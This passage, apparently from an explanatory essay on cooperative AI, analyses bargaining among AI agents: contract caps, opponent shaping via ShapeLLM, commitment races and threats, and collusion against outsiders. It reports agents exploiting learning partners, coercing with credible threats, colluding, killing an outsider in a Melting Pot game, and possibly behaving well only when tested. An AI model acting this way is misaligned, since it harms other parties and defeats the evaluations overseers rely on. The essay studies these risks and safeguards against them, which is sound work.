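A platform could try to limit this by capping payments. Suppose Row may propose contracts with two terms: a fine for a player that defects alone, and a fee that Column pays Row if both cooperate. If Row cooperates, Column gets 2 minus the fee by cooperating and 3 minus the fine by defecting. Column therefore cooperates if

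fee ≤ fine − 1

Row wants the highest fee that Column will accept, so it sets the fine at the cap. The results are:

| Cap on each payment | Row | Column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Below 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Lowering the cap makes the split more equal until the cap reaches 1. Below that, the fine is too small to deter defection, and the whole gain from cooperation disappears. To choose the best cap, the platform would have to know exactly how much a player gains by defecting. If that amount were 1.2 instead of 1, a cap of 1 would not secure mutual cooperation.

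Tossing a coin to decide who proposes would be safer. Each player would then have an equal chance of getting 3 or 1, for an average of 2, and the platform wouldn't need to know the payoffs. Christoffersen and colleagues' result can fail if players' moves affect who proposes next, but a single toss before the game avoids that. Any one game would still end unequally, which matters if the players meet only once or if a bad result would ruin one of them. Voting on contracts doesn't guarantee equal shares either, since the models in *CoopEval* voted and still got unequal ones.

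Column's developer could also train it to veto any contract that leaves it with less than 2. If Row knows this, its best proposal gives Column 2. But if Row's developer has trained it to insist on 2.5 for itself, the two agents will never sign a contract, and both will get 1.

### Training an agent to exploit its partner

An agent can also get unequal terms without a contract, by teaching its partner to accept them. Suppose Row, in a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates 60 per cent of the time after Column has cooperated and never after Column has defected. Each time Column cooperates, it gives up 1 now and can expect to gain 1.2 in the next round. If Column learns only from its own reward, it will learn to cooperate every time and earn 1.2 a round, while Row earns 2.4. The pair's normalised welfare is 0.8, so they look quite cooperative.

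Opponent shaping can train agents to do this. LOLA agents earned more than the naive learners they played, and Lee and colleagues' learned rule also exploited naive learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended the technique to language models with ShapeLLM, a method that trains one model on what it earns over the whole period in which its partner is learning, so it has an incentive to influence what the partner learns. In games including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models steered their partners towards exploitable outcomes. In a Stag Hunt and a more cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method improved the group's payoff.

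Developers who train agents to shape others may therefore get cooperation or exploitation, depending on the game and on how the partner learns. The Advantage Alignment agents that Piche and colleagues tested resisted new selfish opponents, but those agents were no longer learning. A shaping agent influences a partner that is still learning, so agents that keep learning after release could be easier to exploit than those tests suggest.

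### Threats and the race to commit

Binding commitments can also help an agent extract better terms. Stastny and colleagues quote an example from Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. A board of directors authorises an agent to buy a house for up to $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the buyer can get the house for $16,000, unless the seller has already committed to a price of $19,000, in which case there is no sale. The researchers compare trained agents to these negotiators because training can fix the terms an agent will insist on.

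Each side therefore has an incentive to commit first. In a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents may want to commit as early as possible, before they have learned or thought much, and that such hasty commitments could be disastrous. Even learning about a partner can be a disadvantage, because an agent that discovers its partner won't concede has a reason to give in.

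The game about welfare measures illustrates the potential losses. If Row visibly commits to being stubborn, Column does best to be flexible and take 1 instead of nothing. If Column commits first, Row does best to be flexible. If neither can see whether the other has committed, Row gains by committing when it thinks the chance that Column has committed is below one third, and the same threshold applies to Column. If each commits with a probability of one third, both commit in one game out of nine and get nothing. Across all games, Row averages 2.67 and Column 1.33, compared with 3 and 1.5 if both had stayed flexible. The losses could be much greater in games where a clash is worse than missing a concert. Kokotajlo's argument is theoretical, though, and doesn't establish how often real agents would race to commit.

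Commitment also makes otherwise empty threats credible. Suppose Row can destroy something worth 3 to Column, but loses 1 by doing so. A selfish Row has no reason to do this, so Column can ignore the threat. But if Row can bind itself to do it unless Column pays 2, Column does best to pay. If Column has already bound itself never to pay and Row still binds itself to the threat, Row loses 1 and Column loses 3. Trivedi and colleagues make a similar point about AI capabilities in general, that an agent that can credibly commit to a peaceful agreement may also be able to commit to coercion.

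Threats can also undermine the right to refuse a contract. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, Column can hold out for at least 1 because it can get that much without signing. If Row could credibly threaten to reduce this to 0, it could propose a contract that gave Column almost nothing and Row nearly all of the 4.

A platform can reduce the danger by enforcing only commitments that everyone bound or targeted by them has accepted. Column would not accept a commitment that lets Row threaten it. But if agents can prove to each other which program they are running, as in program equilibrium, Row may make its threat credible without the platform's help.

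### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Requiring consent from everyone in an agreement doesn't protect people outside it. If the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two shops, "cooperating" might mean keeping prices high, and a successful cartel would then score a normalised welfare of 1. Economists call this collusion, and both training agents to cooperate and giving them communication and commitment can make it easier.

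Enforceable deals can help the agents that make them while hurting others. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments with the game Diplomacy, agents that could make such deals in pairs won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. Only one player can win a game, so the players left out of the deals won less often. Alliances are a normal part of Diplomacy, but the same ability would be harmful if agents bidding in an auction agreed to keep their bids low.

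Trivedi and colleagues also describe an example from the Melting Pot contest, though they give no measure of how often it happened. In a game about territory, two agents from the same team killed the only outsider and then shared the land. The two agents cooperated well with each other, and killing the outsider didn't hurt their score because the contest counted only the team's rewards.

Group-reward training has the same problem if the group is too narrow. An agent trained on the sum of its teammates' rewards will take an action that raises that sum by 2 but lowers an outsider's payoff by 5, because the outsider's loss doesn't appear in its reward. If the developer includes the outsider's payoff, the action scores −3 and training discourages it. However, the developer may not know that payoff, and its customers may not want an agent that weighs outsiders' interests equally with theirs.

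Contracts have a similar limit, because only the signers have a say in the terms. A platform could let outsiders object, but anyone with a veto could demand payment for not using it. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that future contests also measure how a team's agents affect the other agents' rewards, which would at least show researchers when cooperation in one group harms another. Tewolde says he and his colleagues are now studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier, and whether weaker agents would suffer as stronger ones enter.

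### Who can change what

A developer can train its own agents to accept several ideas of fairness, refuse lopsided deals or consider outsiders, but it can't train the agents its own will meet. A platform can choose who proposes contracts and which commitments it enforces. But it can't see most of what an agent learned in training, and it has no authority over deals made elsewhere. Users have the least control. They can choose an agent and give it instructions, but the other side's users may give their agents very different instructions.

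Tewolde argues for changing the platform because its designer may have little control over the goals of agents from different providers. He proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, similar to the model cards that AI companies release. A card would describe what the mechanism requires, what researchers have proved about it, how well it worked in tests and what safety failures they observed. Developers could, for example, check a contract system's card to see whether the proposer tends to keep the gains.

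In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli focuses on the agents and questions how much we can learn from more experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such games are much simpler than real situations, small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour, and the model's training data may include discussions of the games. A model may also cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goals, or because it detects that it is being tested. These objections apply to much of the evidence on language models in earlier sections, and *CoopEval*'s use of neutral labels addresses only some of them.

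Tilli proposes that researchers study one property of agents at a time, testing how much it affects the results when agents interact and, separately, how much of it a given agent has. Her list includes altruism, keeping commitments even when doing so is disadvantageous, judging whether others are trustworthy, upholding established norms by sanctioning others, and exploitability. She doesn't claim that every property on the list is desirable. It also includes credibility, which an agent can use to make promises or threats, and skill at coercion.

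The two proposals are compatible. Tilli limits hers to agents but accepts that safe interaction will also need outside infrastructure, and Tewolde acknowledges that designers control different things in different settings. A platform could use tests of agents' properties to decide whom to admit, or require a larger deposit from agents that often break agreements. But it would need tests that agents can't easily recognise, because an agent that behaves well only when tested would pass and could then cheat.
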